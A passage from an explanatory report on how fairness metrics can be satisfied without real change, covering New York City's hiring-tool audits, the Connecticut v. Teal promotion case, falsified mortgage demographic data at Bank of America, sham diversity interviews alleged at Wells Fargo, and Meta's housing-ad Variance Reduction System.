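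Among the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing information, 70 percent of the ratios had a lower limit below 0.8. These limits are a worst case, because each assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to the group being examined, which cannot be true of every group at once. The 70 percent also includes ratios that were already below 0.8, and it gives equal weight to tiny groups, for which a few missing answers can produce almost any ratio. If unknown applicants are assumed to have the same mix of groups as known ones, the figure falls to 28 percent. The researchers doubt that assumption, because earlier work on demographic data in hiring suggests that people who decline to answer differ from those who answer.

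Both figures show that many audits cannot rule out low true ratios, not that the true ratios are low. How serious this is depends on the size of the group. The city's larger example has 250 applicants with unknown sex or race. If all 250 were women whom the tool had rejected, the ratio for women would fall only from 0.98 to 0.81, but if all were rejected Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants would fall from 0.84 to 0.51.

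Employers could narrow these ranges because they know how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. In the example with 60 unknown applicants, if the tool selected 27 of them and the comparison rate stays at 0.5, the possible ratios run from 0.68 to 1.13 instead of from 0.56 to 1.31. The law does not require employers to publish how many unknown applicants the tool selected, though Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws do so.

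### The above-the-median measure

For a tool that scores applicants, the audit counts any score above the sample's median as a success. This measure is easy to calculate and lets an auditor compare tools that use different scoring scales, but it treats an applicant just above the median the same as the best applicant in the pool.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the audit reports an impact ratio of 1. But 16 of the 20 highest scorers are men and 4 are women. An employer that advances the top tenth of applicants therefore selects 16 percent of the men and 4 percent of the women, a ratio of 0.25.

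Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) made this criticism in *Local Law 144* before enforcement began. They worked at Holistic AI, which later produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' dataset. They considered the median an improvement over an earlier draft of the city's rule, which compared groups' average scores, but still inadequate.

In one of their theoretical examples, two groups have bell-shaped score distributions with the same average, 50, but different spreads. Half of each group scores above 50, so the city's ratio is 1. With standard deviations of 6 and 14, an employer that advances everyone who scores above 70 takes about 7.7 percent of the widely spread group and only 0.04 percent of the other. If the employer lowers the cut-off to 44, it takes 84 percent of the narrow group and 67 percent of the wide one, so the wide group is now at a disadvantage. No single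 ratio can describe this tool, because the employer's cut-off determines which group is disadvantaged.

They also tested real data from a recruitment company that had scored 77,460 candidates from 0 to 100 and used 50 as its cut-off. The company had trained ten models, and checking each for sex and for ethnicity gave 20 comparisons. The researchers found four cases, all involving ethnicity, in which a group's ratio was below 0.8 at either the median or the company's cut-off, but not at both. An audit using the median would have missed a low ratio in three of these cases and, in the fourth, reported one that was absent at the company's cut-off.

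The three hidden cases differ in importance. In one, the ratio for Black candidates was 0.800 at the median and 0.786 at the cut-off, a trivial difference that happens to cross the 0.8 threshold. In another, the median measure did not reveal a ratio of 0.75 for candidates of two or more races, but it did show a ratio of 0.72 for Black candidates, so a reader of the audit would have seen a warning. The most troubling case is a model with no ratio below 0.84 at the median but a ratio of 0.78 for candidates of two or more races at the cut-off. The median measure did reasonably well here, but the test was easy because the company's cut-off was in the middle of the scale. An employer that interviews only the top few percent could see much larger differences between the ratios at the median and at its cut-off.

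Filippi and colleagues propose two measures that take every possible cut-off into account. Let R(p) be a group's impact ratio when the employer rejects the lowest-scoring share *p* of all applicants, so the city's measure is R(0.5). The first alternative is the average of R(p) as *p* runs from 0 to 1, and the second is the share of cut-offs at which R(p) is at least 0.8. For candidates of two or more races in the model just described, that share was 0.66, so the ratio would be below 0.8 at about a third of possible cut-offs.

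Both alternatives give weight to cut-offs that no employer would use, unless the auditor adjusts the weights. Filippi and colleagues accept that it is better to measure the ratio at the employer's own cut-off when that is known. This is harder when an audit pools many employers with different cut-offs, but the auditor can at least report the ratio at several of them. For example, DCI Consulting Group's audit for Burlington sorted applicants into three tiers and gave results for two cut-offs, one below the top tier and one below the second.

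The city's rules set a minimum, so auditors may add such results but do not have to. An employer that reports only the median ratio and then interviews the top tenth complies fully. There is no evidence that any employer has used the median to conceal a disparity it knew about.

### Breaches of the rules

Most of the practices above are lawful, and Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small subset of the problems they found to non-compliance. The most common omission, a minor one, was the date the employer began using the tool. Employers must publish this date, but the researchers could not find it for 86 percent of the audits. Vendors, whom the law does not bind, posted some of these audits. Leaving out the date also does not improve a ratio, so carelessness is a more likely explanation than gaming.

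The choice of comparison group can raise a ratio. Suppose three groups have selection rates of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45. The city's formula divides each rate by the highest, so the third group's ratio is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. If the auditor divides by 0.50 instead, it becomes 0.90, and the first group's ratio becomes 1.2. A ratio above 1 is impossible under the official definition, but 54 percent of audits had at least one. Most of these were DCI Consulting Group's audits of HireVue tools, which describe an aggregation method that sometimes led to a different comparison group. One other audit seems to have used the highest rate among groups that made up more than 2 percent of the data, which is a defensible reading of the exclusion for small groups. Gerchick and colleagues generally attribute the ratios above 1 to differing interpretations of the rule. The auditors' intent is unknown, but they reported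 these ratios openly, and little here suggests deceit.

Guessing applicants' race or sex is a clearer breach. DCWP prohibits it, yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that the practice persists, often based on applicants' names. One described a client that had no data on sex and assumed an even split between men and women because the national population is roughly evenly split. If the client applied that split both to its applicants and to those the tool selected, the ratio would be exactly 1 regardless of whom the tool selected. Of these cases, this one comes closest to inventing a result, but it rests on one auditor's recollection of an unnamed client. The client's intent is also unknown, since it may have wanted a good ratio or simply needed to fill in missing data.

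## Satisfying a count without changing who is hired, promoted or lent to

Court and regulatory records can show intent more directly than published audits of hiring software. Such records exist for three American cases, none of which depends on machine learning. The cases concern a written test, a telephone questionnaire and a rule about job interviews.

### A promotion test in Connecticut

Winnie Teal and three other Black employees of Connecticut's Department of Income Maintenance had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years. To become permanent supervisors, they had to pass a written exam, which 329 candidates took in December 1978. All four failed, and in April 1979 they sued, arguing that the test disproportionately excluded Black candidates and was unrelated to the job.

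More than a year later, and about a month before the trial, the state chose its permanent supervisors from the candidates who had passed. It considered their past performance, their supervisors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, seniority. It then applied what an appeals court called an affirmative-action program, a description the state disputed. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Connecticut et al. v. Teal et al* (1982) gives the numbers at each stage, from which the ratios follow:

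| Stage | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | 206 of 259 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Won promotion after passing | 11 of 26 (42.3%) | 35 of 206 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Won promotion, out of all who took the test | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 35 of 259 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

The last ratio is the product of the other two, so the second stage more than cancelled the effect of the first. Under New York's formula, the impact ratio for the whole process would be 1 for Black candidates and 0.59 for white candidates.

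The test alone clearly fails the four-fifths rule. Another 15 candidates had no recorded race, but even if the nine who passed were all Black and the six who failed were all white, the ratio would be 0.79, still below the required 0.8. The state apparently foresaw the problem, because after Black candidates averaged 6.7 points less than white candidates, it set the pass mark at 65, below the average score of 70.4.

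Connecticut argued that only the "bottom line" mattered, and that the process as a whole had favoured Black candidates. The trial court agreed, but the Supreme Court rejected the defence by five votes to four. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, protects individuals, and that an employer cannot excuse discrimination against some employees by treating others of the same race well. The 11 promotions did not help the 22 Black candidates who had failed the test. The state therefore still had to show that the test measured skills a supervisor needs.

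Connecticut also relied on the federal guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Under those guidelines, agencies would not usually take enforcement action over one part of a selection process if the whole process had no adverse impact. The majority read this as a policy about which cases agencies would bring, which did not change what the law required. An employer could therefore avoid agency enforcement and still lose a lawsuit brought by a rejected applicant.

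Justice Lewis Powell argued in dissent that because the plaintiffs had proved their case with group figures from one stage, the state should be able to answer with group figures for the whole process. He also predicted that the ruling would push employers to drop tests or, if they were short of money, to hire by quota, and that it might reduce minority hiring.

According to a footnote in Powell's dissent, an employer could get around the ruling by making the test one factor in a single overall decision instead of a pass-fail barrier, so that only the final totals would count. Powell observed that Connecticut could have promoted substantially fewer Black candidates this way without liability. Under the four-fifths rule, six Black promotions out of 46 would have been enough, since promoting 6 of 48 Black candidates (12.5 percent) and 40 of 259 white candidates (15.4 percent) gives a ratio of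 0.81.

Powell is right that a disparate-impact claim requires group figures. But the majority has the better argument about this test, because if it was irrelevant to the job, it wrongly excluded people regardless of who was promoted later. The footnote resembles the loophole in New York's scope rule, where an employer can change its legal position by rearranging the weights. But using a combined score can also change who keeps the job, since a strong supervisor who did badly on the test could still keep it.

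The timing suggests that state officials were thinking about the trial, but no court found that they made the promotions in order to win it. Eleven people also got real jobs. Connecticut ended up with a racially mixed group of supervisors, but the final total could not show whether each candidate had an equal chance.

### Mortgage applicants who had "declined" to answer

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires lenders to ask applicants for their race, ethnicity and sex, and to report the answers to the government. Regulators use the data to look for discriminatory lending, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Fines Bank of America Over Mortgage Lending Data Submissions*. Applicants may refuse to answer. If they refuse during a telephone application, the loan officer records that they did not provide the information.

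The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, found in its *Consent Order* (2023) that many Bank of America loan officers recorded refusals to give demographic information from applicants they had not asked. The bank had noticed in early 2013 that about 13 percent of applications in its branch-based lending channel lacked this information, compared with about 10 percent at other large banks. That July it began a monthly report on individual loan officers in the channel. The companywide rate fell from 13 percent to 6 percent by early 2016. The bank stopped the reports that year, and the rate rose to 9 percent within a year and 17 percent by the beginning of 2020.

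The share of applicants who refused to state their race probably did not halve and then nearly triple on that schedule. The bank received more than 300,000 applications a year, so the difference between 6 and 17 percent is about 33,000 applications a year.

In 2020, after one customer complained, the bank found 113 loan officers who had recorded a refusal on every application they took between January and March. It later found about 290 others who had done the same over some three-month period between 2016 and 2021. The bank had more than 4,500 loan officers, who averaged roughly 17 applications each per quarter. If a tenth of applicants really refuse, the chance that even five in a row do so is 1 in 100,000.

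Falsely recording that applicants declined to give their race weakens every later test of fairness. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 Black applicants and 80 of 100 white applicants, a ratio of 0.75. If its staff record 20 of the rejected Black applicants as having declined to give their race, the remaining data show 60 of 80 Black applicants approved, and the ratio rises to 0.94. The CFPB did not find that Bank of America's staff chose whom to ask in this way. But even haphazard omissions shrink the sample and, as in New York's audits, widen the range of ratios consistent with the data. If a loan officer never asks, no ratio can be calculated for that officer, so nobody can check from the data whether the officer treats Black and white applicants alike.

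The missing answers are also hard to correct for afterwards. A false refusal looks the same in the data as a real one, so an analyst who tries to correct for them by studying people who decline to give their race will be studying the wrong people. Analysts can estimate race from surnames and addresses, but the estimates are guesses. The bank's own compliance staff, regulators, journalists and plaintiffs all have to work with the same incomplete data.

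The loan officers' false entries look deliberate. The bank required them to read the questions aloud from a script, and nobody can mistake a question they never asked for one that an applicant refused to answer. The CFPB also concluded that the bank's false reports were not good-faith errors. The officers completed the form without asking the questions the law required them to ask. They may only have wanted to save time or avoid an awkward question, since the CFPB did not find that anyone was hiding discrimination.

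Management's intent is less clear. PYMNTS reports that the CFPB, in its press release, accused the bank of knowing about the problem since 2013 and ignoring it. The order itself describes three years of monitoring that worked, then a decision to stop, but gives no reason for stopping. The bank paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The CFPB ended the order in June 2025, after the bank met its obligations (CFPB's *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025)).

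### Interviews for filled jobs at Wells Fargo

Mortgage data that records race can damage a lender. Bloomberg used such data to report that in 2020 Wells Fargo approved 47 percent of refinancing applications from Black homeowners and 72 percent of those from white homeowners, a ratio of 0.65. Approval rates alone do not account for differences in credit history. The figures appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting-in-Part and Denying-in-Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2024), a ruling in a shareholder lawsuit over the bank's lending and hiring.

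The hiring dispute began with Wells Fargo's own rule that at least half of the people interviewed for most US jobs paying more than $100,000 had to be "diverse". The term covered race, ethnicity, sex, sexual orientation, disability and military service. The bank reported that, as of the end of 2020, 91 percent of the openings covered by the rule had a diverse slate of interviewees. A manager could meet the rule by adding an interview, without changing a hiring decision.

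In May 2022, The New York Times reported that seven current and former employees said they had interviewed diverse candidates for jobs already promised to someone else, on instructions from their bosses or human resources managers. One of them, former executive Joseph Bruno, had complained in a September 2021 email to about 250 colleagues. A recruiting consultant later told the shareholders' lawyers that 70 to 80 percent of openings in commercial banking involved such interviews. That estimate comes from one former employee, and no court has tested it.

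Wells Fargo said it had researched the newspaper's specific allegations before publication and could not corroborate them. It added that if individual employees were behaving this way, "we do not tolerate it". In June 2022 it paused the policy, saying it wanted to make sure managers and recruiters understood how to apply it. It restored a revised version that August, according to Banking Dive. The bank also said that racially or ethnically diverse people made up 36.9 percent of its hires at $100,000 or more in 2019 and 42.3 percent in 2021. If the comparison is sound, hiring did change, but the rise does not show that the interview rule caused the change or that the interviews were genuine.

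In court the bank argued that it had promised only to interview diverse candidates, not to hire them. The judge rejected this argument in *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), because the bank had presented its own policy to investors as a way to improve workforce diversity, and interviewing people who had no chance of an offer could not do that. When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that such interviews took place.

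The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission both closed their investigations without enforcement action (Dale, 2024). In May 2026, the judge approved an $85 million settlement of the investors' class action (Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fargo's $85 Million Accord With Investors Gets Final Nod* (2026)). The money goes to people who bought the bank's stock, not to the job candidates it interviewed, and Courthouse News' *$85 million settlement over Wells Fargo hiring practices inches toward approval* put the average recovery at about 5.6 cents a share.

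Shareholders had also sued directors on the bank's behalf. Under that settlement, Wells Fargo will create a $100 million fund to help borrowers with mortgages and will receive $10 million from its directors' insurance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Final Approval of Proposed Settlement* (2026). The bank maintained that the claims in this suit had no merit (Banking Dive). Both cases settled a few months before trial, so no court decided whether the claims were true.

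Without a finding or public record that proves the practice, intent is graded as unknown. That grade fits awkwardly, because a manager who interviews someone for a job that is already filled, just to complete a slate, can hardly do so by accident. The dispute is about how often this happened and who ordered it.

The bank said it kept records of every job interview, and these could have answered part of the question. Suppose 100 openings each have four interviewees, two of them diverse, so every slate complies. If diverse candidates receive only 10 of the 100 jobs, their success rate is 5 percent, against 45 percent for the others. A gap that large would give the bank reason to compare the interview dates for these openings with the dates on which managers chose someone, though it would not prove that the interviews were fake.

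### Staff who game a target and companies that game a regulator

If the employees' accounts are accurate, Wells Fargo's managers were gaming their employer's target. Senior executives may have believed the 91 percent figure when they published it, but that explanation becomes harder to accept once someone has told them otherwise. Bruno emailed the chief executive, Charles Scharf, six months before the bank again described the policy to shareholders in March 2022. Phillip Miller, an outside job applicant, had written to the board in February 2021 to ask whether the bank was considering Black candidates only to meet its diversity goals. The bank's investigators found Miller's allegations of race discrimination unsubstantiated.

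The bank argued that nobody had shown the executives read these messages. The judge held that the complaints, together with the executives' close attention to diversity data, supported a strong inference that they knew. If the case had gone to trial and the plaintiffs had proved this, it would have been an example of a company misleading its investors with a number its own staff had gamed.

Loan officers at Bank of America created the false records, and the bank passed them on to the government. The bank was liable for the reports whether or not its executives knew how the staff had produced them. That liability gives a company a reason to supervise its staff, which is useful when employees rather than executives are gaming the measure. In Connecticut, by contrast, the state itself made the promotions and then offered the totals to a court as its defence.

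Supervision can create another target for staff to game. In 2023, Bank of America told its loan officers to flag each call on which they had collected an applicant's race, ethnicity and sex. The bank audited the flagged calls and found that some officers had not asked for this information. The CFPB's order requires the bank to set a target for the rate of missing answers and to coach officers who exceed it. An officer could meet that target by guessing applicants' race, which might be worse than leaving it unknown, though there is no sign that anyone did. The order therefore also requires the bank to record telephone applications and audit a sample of them. A recording is much harder to game than a rate or a flag, because a reviewer can hear whether the officer asked.

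## Meeting the agreed formula in Meta's housing advertisements

Regulators sometimes negotiate a fairness measure with the company that has to meet it. The US Justice Department did this with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, after suing it in June 2022 over housing advertisements. Advertisers on these platforms choose who is eligible to see an advertisement, such as adults in one city, and Meta's software then favours the people it predicts will find it relevant. The department alleged that these predictions relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex, so that the people who saw a housing advertisement differed from those eligible to see it. Some advertisers interviewed by ProPublica were surprised to learn that they could not reach a diverse audience even if they tried.

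The court approved a settlement six days after the Justice Department sued Meta. According to the department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed. It also agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), software that changes who sees housing advertisements. Meta did not admit the allegations, and under the terms the department published, the settlement is not a finding of liability.

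### The formula and the targets

The settlement counts impressions. An impression is one showing of an advertisement to one user, so a person who sees it five times accounts for five impressions. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, set out the calculation. For each group *g*, the delivered share *d* is the group's share of the advertisement's impressions. The eligible share *e* is the group's share of all impressions, from any advertiser, that the eligible audience received over the previous 30 days. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

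variance = ½ × Σ |e(g) − d(g)|

Suppose the eligible shares are 50 percent men and 50 percent women, and the delivered shares are 40 percent and 60 percent. Each group is off by 0.1, the sum is 0.2, and the variance is 0.1, or 10 percent. Moving 10 percent of the impressions from women to men would make the shares match. (This has nothing to do with what statisticians call variance.)

Meta calculates one variance for sex and another for race, which it divides into four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and other. Users report their sex, but Meta estimates their race from surnames and ZIP codes.

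The eligible share depends on how much people use the platform. If an audience has equal numbers of men and women, but the women received 60 percent of the past month's impressions, a perfect score requires 60 percent of the ad's impressions to go to women. This baseline is sensible because Meta can only show advertisements to people who open its apps.

The settlement sets targets for coverage, the share of housing advertisements whose variance is no more than 10 percent or 5 percent, rather than a limit for every advertisement. The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that it had agreed on these targets with Meta, which would have to meet them in stages. The table gives the targets and results for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions. The figures for early 2023 come from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and those for late 2023 from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification*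 (2024), both by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's compliance.

| Measure | Target, January–April 2023 | Result | Target, September–December 2023 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance within 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 94.8% |
| Sex, variance within 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 86.9% |
| Race, variance within 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 82.3% |
| Race, variance within 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 63.4% |

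Meta met every target, but its margin for race at the 10 percent limit shrank from 5 points to 1.3. The margin could have shrunk because Meta wanted only to pass and aimed just above the target, or because race was harder to balance. Since both are possible and coverage rose over the year, the narrow pass is weak evidence for either explanation.

### How the system adjusts bids

Whenever Meta has space to show a user an advertisement, it holds an automatic auction among the candidates. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the VRS intervenes. They built it as engineers at Meta. Each advertisement's total bid is:

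total bid = advertiser's bid × VRS multiplier + quality score

Suppose a housing advertisement has an advertiser bid of 4 and a quality score of 2, and its strongest rival has a total of 7. With a multiplier of 1 on the bid, the advertisement's total is 6 and it loses. Raising the multiplier to 1.5 brings its total to 8, so it wins.

The software uses a numerical summary of the user's activity and the latest information on which groups the advertisement is under-serving to predict whether showing it to this user would reduce the variance. If so, the software raises the bid by a fixed multiplier, which the engineers set to lift a housing advertisement to the top of the auction about 40 percent of the time. If not, it leaves the bid alone or, in another version of the system, lowers it enough to put the advertisement last about 85 percent of the time.

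The software never receives an individual user's race or sex. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system achieves its goal, the effect is the same as if it had used them directly.

### What Guidehouse verified

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer, the Justice Department agreed, and Meta pays the firm. Guidehouse recalculated the variance of each housing advertisement from totals that Meta supplied. Its coverage figures matched Meta's exactly in both reports, as expected when both apply the same formula to the same totals. Imana and colleagues object that Guidehouse could do little to confirm those totals because it had no access to Meta's internal data.

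Besides repeating the arithmetic, Guidehouse invented a set of users and advertisements, had Meta process them, and compared the output with its own calculations. This test can catch a mistake in Meta's method, but not a wrong count of real impressions.

Guidehouse also used the invented data to examine the random noise that Meta adds to its counts to protect users' privacy. Coverage at the 5 percent limit averaged 32.9 percent with the noise and 54.2 percent without it. The noise made Meta's results look worse, so Meta is unlikely to have added it to inflate its score. But Imana and colleagues point out that the noise gives Meta a ready explanation for any discrepancy an outsider finds.

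Guidehouse's questions about sampling led Meta to discover a fault. Meta estimates the eligible shares from a sample of users, and in late 2023 about a tenth of the samples contained less than three-quarters of the users Meta had requested. Guidehouse estimated how much this could have inflated coverage and concluded that Meta would have passed anyway. That conclusion is plausible but not certain, because Guidehouse had sampling data for only five weeks of the four-month period and had to extrapolate.

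According to the Justice Department, Meta had to provide any information necessary to verify that it met the targets, and the court could resolve disputes over this. More access would have made the totals more trustworthy without changing what they measured. Imana and colleagues find three gaps in what the totals measured.

### Counting impressions instead of people

Suppose men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, and Meta shows an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Men and women each receive half of the impressions, so the variance is zero, even though 100 men and only one woman have seen the advertisement.

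People may need to see an advertisement more than once before they act on it, but showing it repeatedly to one woman does not inform the women who never see it. Meta similarly says it wants fairer delivery because people can more easily pursue a new job or home when they know what is available. How many people know depends on an advertisement's reach, the number of different people who see it. Imana and colleagues recommend calculating the variance from reach instead of impressions.

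*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) adds that the system ignores combinations of race and sex. Suppose an eligible audience has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, all using the platform equally. If an advertisement goes only to Black men and white women, in equal numbers, the variance is zero for both race and sex, even though Black women and white men never see it. New York's audits of hiring software would detect this kind of disparity, because the city requires ratios for the combined groups.

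In its complaint, the Justice Department also alleged discrimination by religion, disability and family status, among other characteristics, but the formula covers only sex and estimated race or ethnicity.

### Counting every advertisement equally

An advertisement with 2,000 impressions counts as much towards coverage as one with a million. Suppose Meta runs 81 advertisements with 2,000 impressions each, all within the limit, and 19 with a million each, all outside it. Coverage is then 81 percent, which meets the target for race, but less than 1 percent of all impressions come from advertisements within the limit.

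To estimate how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues sampled about 33,000 political advertisements that ran on Meta's platforms in the United States in 2024. These had 1.3 billion impressions in total, most of which went to a few large campaigns. The largest 19 percent of advertisements accounted for 78.9 percent of the impressions. The largest 39 percent, which is the share Meta may leave out at the 5 percent limit for race, accounted for 90.3 percent.

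These figures are based on the assumption that housing advertisements vary in size much as political ones do. The sex target is also stricter, since it allows at most 8.3 percent of advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions to exceed the 10 percent limit.

Nobody has shown that Meta exempted large advertisers, so this loophole is only a possibility. Guidehouse's figures are weak evidence against it. In late 2023, race coverage at the 10 percent limit was 82.3 percent for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, but 81.3 percent when advertisements with as few as 300 were included, so the smallest advertisements did worse. These figures reveal little about campaigns with a million impressions, which are probably too rare to affect the average.

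Imana and colleagues want the reviewer to compare the size and spending of advertisements inside and outside the limits. Meta already reports each advertisement's impressions to Guidehouse, so Guidehouse could do part of this now. It could weight coverage by impressions and check whether the result falls far below the official figure.

### Levelling down

Levelling down means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off, with no gain to the other. Suppose men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, and an advertisement has 600 impressions among men and 400 among women, a variance of 10 percent. Meta could bring the variance to zero by adding 200 impressions for women or by removing 200 for men. Both options score the same under the formula, but the first produces 1,200 impressions and the second 800.

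The settlement does not require the total number of impressions to stay the same. Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2024) had warned in *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery* that fairness measures in advertising could backfire. Imana and colleagues report that the simulations in that paper found a risk of levelling down unless the platform is barred from reducing total impressions.

Meta's engineers found that lowering bids helps to meet the formula. In a two-week test on Meta's platforms, the version of the system that only raised bids reduced the share of advertisements over the 10 percent limit by 54 percent for sex and 30 percent for race. The version that could also lower bids reduced it by 76 percent and 54 percent. Lowering a bid makes a housing advertisement less likely to appear to someone in an over-served group, and another advertisement takes its place. The engineers attributed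 the better result to the system's greater flexibility, and there is no sign that they wanted fewer people to see housing advertisements.

Levelling down may satisfy the Fair Housing Act, which forbids discrimination but does not guarantee anyone a certain number of advertisements. A platform that shows fewer housing advertisements, but in equal proportions, has stopped treating groups differently. But this is a poor result for a woman who was missing these advertisements before and still is, especially if the purpose was to tell her about available homes.

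### Thirty-six paired tests

Imana and colleagues tested the system by running two copies of each advertisement, one of them labelled as a housing advertisement to switch the VRS on. Meta requires advertisers to label real housing advertisements, so the researchers used other products: a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service. Each copy had a $20 budget and ran for 24 hours. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. The researchers tested six advertisements for both race and sex on three audiences, which made 36 pairs.

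The system did what the settlement required. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10 percent without the system and below 10 percent with it, and in 15 of them the system brought it below 5 percent. The variance for sex needed less correction, because it was already below 5 percent in 15 of the 18 pairs without the system.

On average, however, the copies with the VRS reached 9.8 percent fewer people and cost 12 percent more per person reached. The higher cost mostly follows from the lower reach. Both copies had the same budget, so a 9.8 percent fall in reach would by itself raise the cost per person by about 11 percent.

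The researchers looked for levelling down in the six pairs that used the hair product, which Meta's software tended to show to Black women. In four of these, both groups lost reach. In a fifth, one group lost a lot of reach without a matching gain for the other. So levelling down did occur, but the evidence comes from one advertisement, and Meta's intent is unknown.

Meta could have made delivery fairer without losing this reach. The researchers also divided the $20 budget equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and ran a separate campaign for each group. In the vast majority of comparisons, these campaigns reached more people in every group than the VRS did, at a lower cost per person. Meta would have to apply this method itself, because advertisers often don't know the race of their audience. It would also have to assign spending openly by estimated race, which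 it designed the VRS to avoid.

These experiments have several weaknesses. The researchers targeted the two copies in each pair at different audiences to stop them from bidding against each other, so the copies may have faced different competition. The researchers also had to infer race from where people lived. Finally, they did not know Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the delivered shares of the copies with the VRS. This method is partly circular, because it assumes that the system hits its target in order to test whether it does. But a separate estimate, based on how many people in each group Meta could match to an account, gave nearly the same shares (43 percent Black instead of 42, and 45 percent male in both), which largely resolves this problem.

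The short duration of the advertisements is a bigger concern. Meta's engineers found that their own test results usually took two weeks to stabilize, and a 24-hour, $20 advertisement may not represent a long campaign with a large budget. The researchers also corrected an error in their original figures for men and say this did not affect their conclusions.

### Job and credit advertisements

The settlement covers only housing. Meta voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit advertisements in the United States in October 2023, according to Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*. Imana and colleagues tested this extension by labelling the hair product in different ways and running it on three audiences:

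| Label | Black share of impressions |
|---|---|
| None (VRS off) | 60–65% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

With an estimated eligible share of 42 percent, the variance stayed above 10 percent under the job and credit labels but not under the housing label. One advertisement over the limit would be weak evidence by itself, because the settlement allows some housing advertisements to exceed it too. The stronger evidence is that the same advertisement met the limit on all three audiences under the housing label.

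Meta did not break any promise that outsiders can check, because it had no binding targets for job and credit advertisements and had not published any of its own. It may have deliberately set looser limits for these categories, or the system may work less well for them. But an employer who read that Meta had "launched the VRS" for job advertisements could reasonably have expected the same protection as for housing.

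### Meta's position and the end of court oversight

Austin, then Meta's vice president of civil rights, argued that approaches to fairness in advertising were still evolving and that Meta could not wait for a consensus before acting. The post also cites the reviewer's confirmation that Meta met the standards it had agreed on with the department. The engineers said they aimed at impressions because the fairness requirements were expressed in terms of impressions.

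This is a stronger defence than most companies have, because a federal agency approved the targets and the system did make delivery more even. It would be stronger still if the department had written the formula alone, but Austin described more than a year of collaboration, and Meta told Guidehouse that some of the parameters, including the privacy noise, dated from that work. It is unclear which side proposed counting impressions. The department shares responsibility for accepting a measure that leaves out reach, since it could have insisted on including it.

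The agreement provided for court oversight through June 27, 2026. Neither Meta nor the department appears to have announced what happened on that date. In December 2023, Meta promised on its page about the system to post the reviewer's reports there as they came out, but as of July 2026 it had not updated the page since. It is therefore unknown whether Meta still applies the VRS to housing advertisements, and with what limits.

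The question matters because companies can become less careful once nobody is checking. Bank of America's rate of missing demographic answers rose within a year after it stopped monitoring its loan officers. An outsider could test whether Meta has done something similar by repeating the paired experiments, which need only an ordinary advertiser's account. The original 36 pairs cost about $1,440 in advertising, at $20 a copy.

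## Choosing among fairness metrics and among models

New York City and the Justice Department each chose a formula before anyone measured the results. An organization that tests its own software often has no set formula, so it chooses the fairness metric itself. It can usually also choose among many models that do the job about equally well. Either choice can make a system look fairer than it is, but even an honest organization has to make both.

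### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The figures below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a 2016 analysis of people scored in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica classed anyone who scored 5 or more as higher risk and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

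| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Had a higher-risk label, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Had a low-risk label, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those with a higher-risk label | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the second and third rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, relied on the last row. Its metric was predictive parity, which requires a high-risk label to be right equally often for each group, and COMPAS nearly met this standard.

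Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that no program could have satisfied both sides. The proof rests on an identity that holds for any group:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

The base rate *p* is the share of the group that reoffends. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people labeled high risk who reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the program labels low risk, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom it labels high risk.

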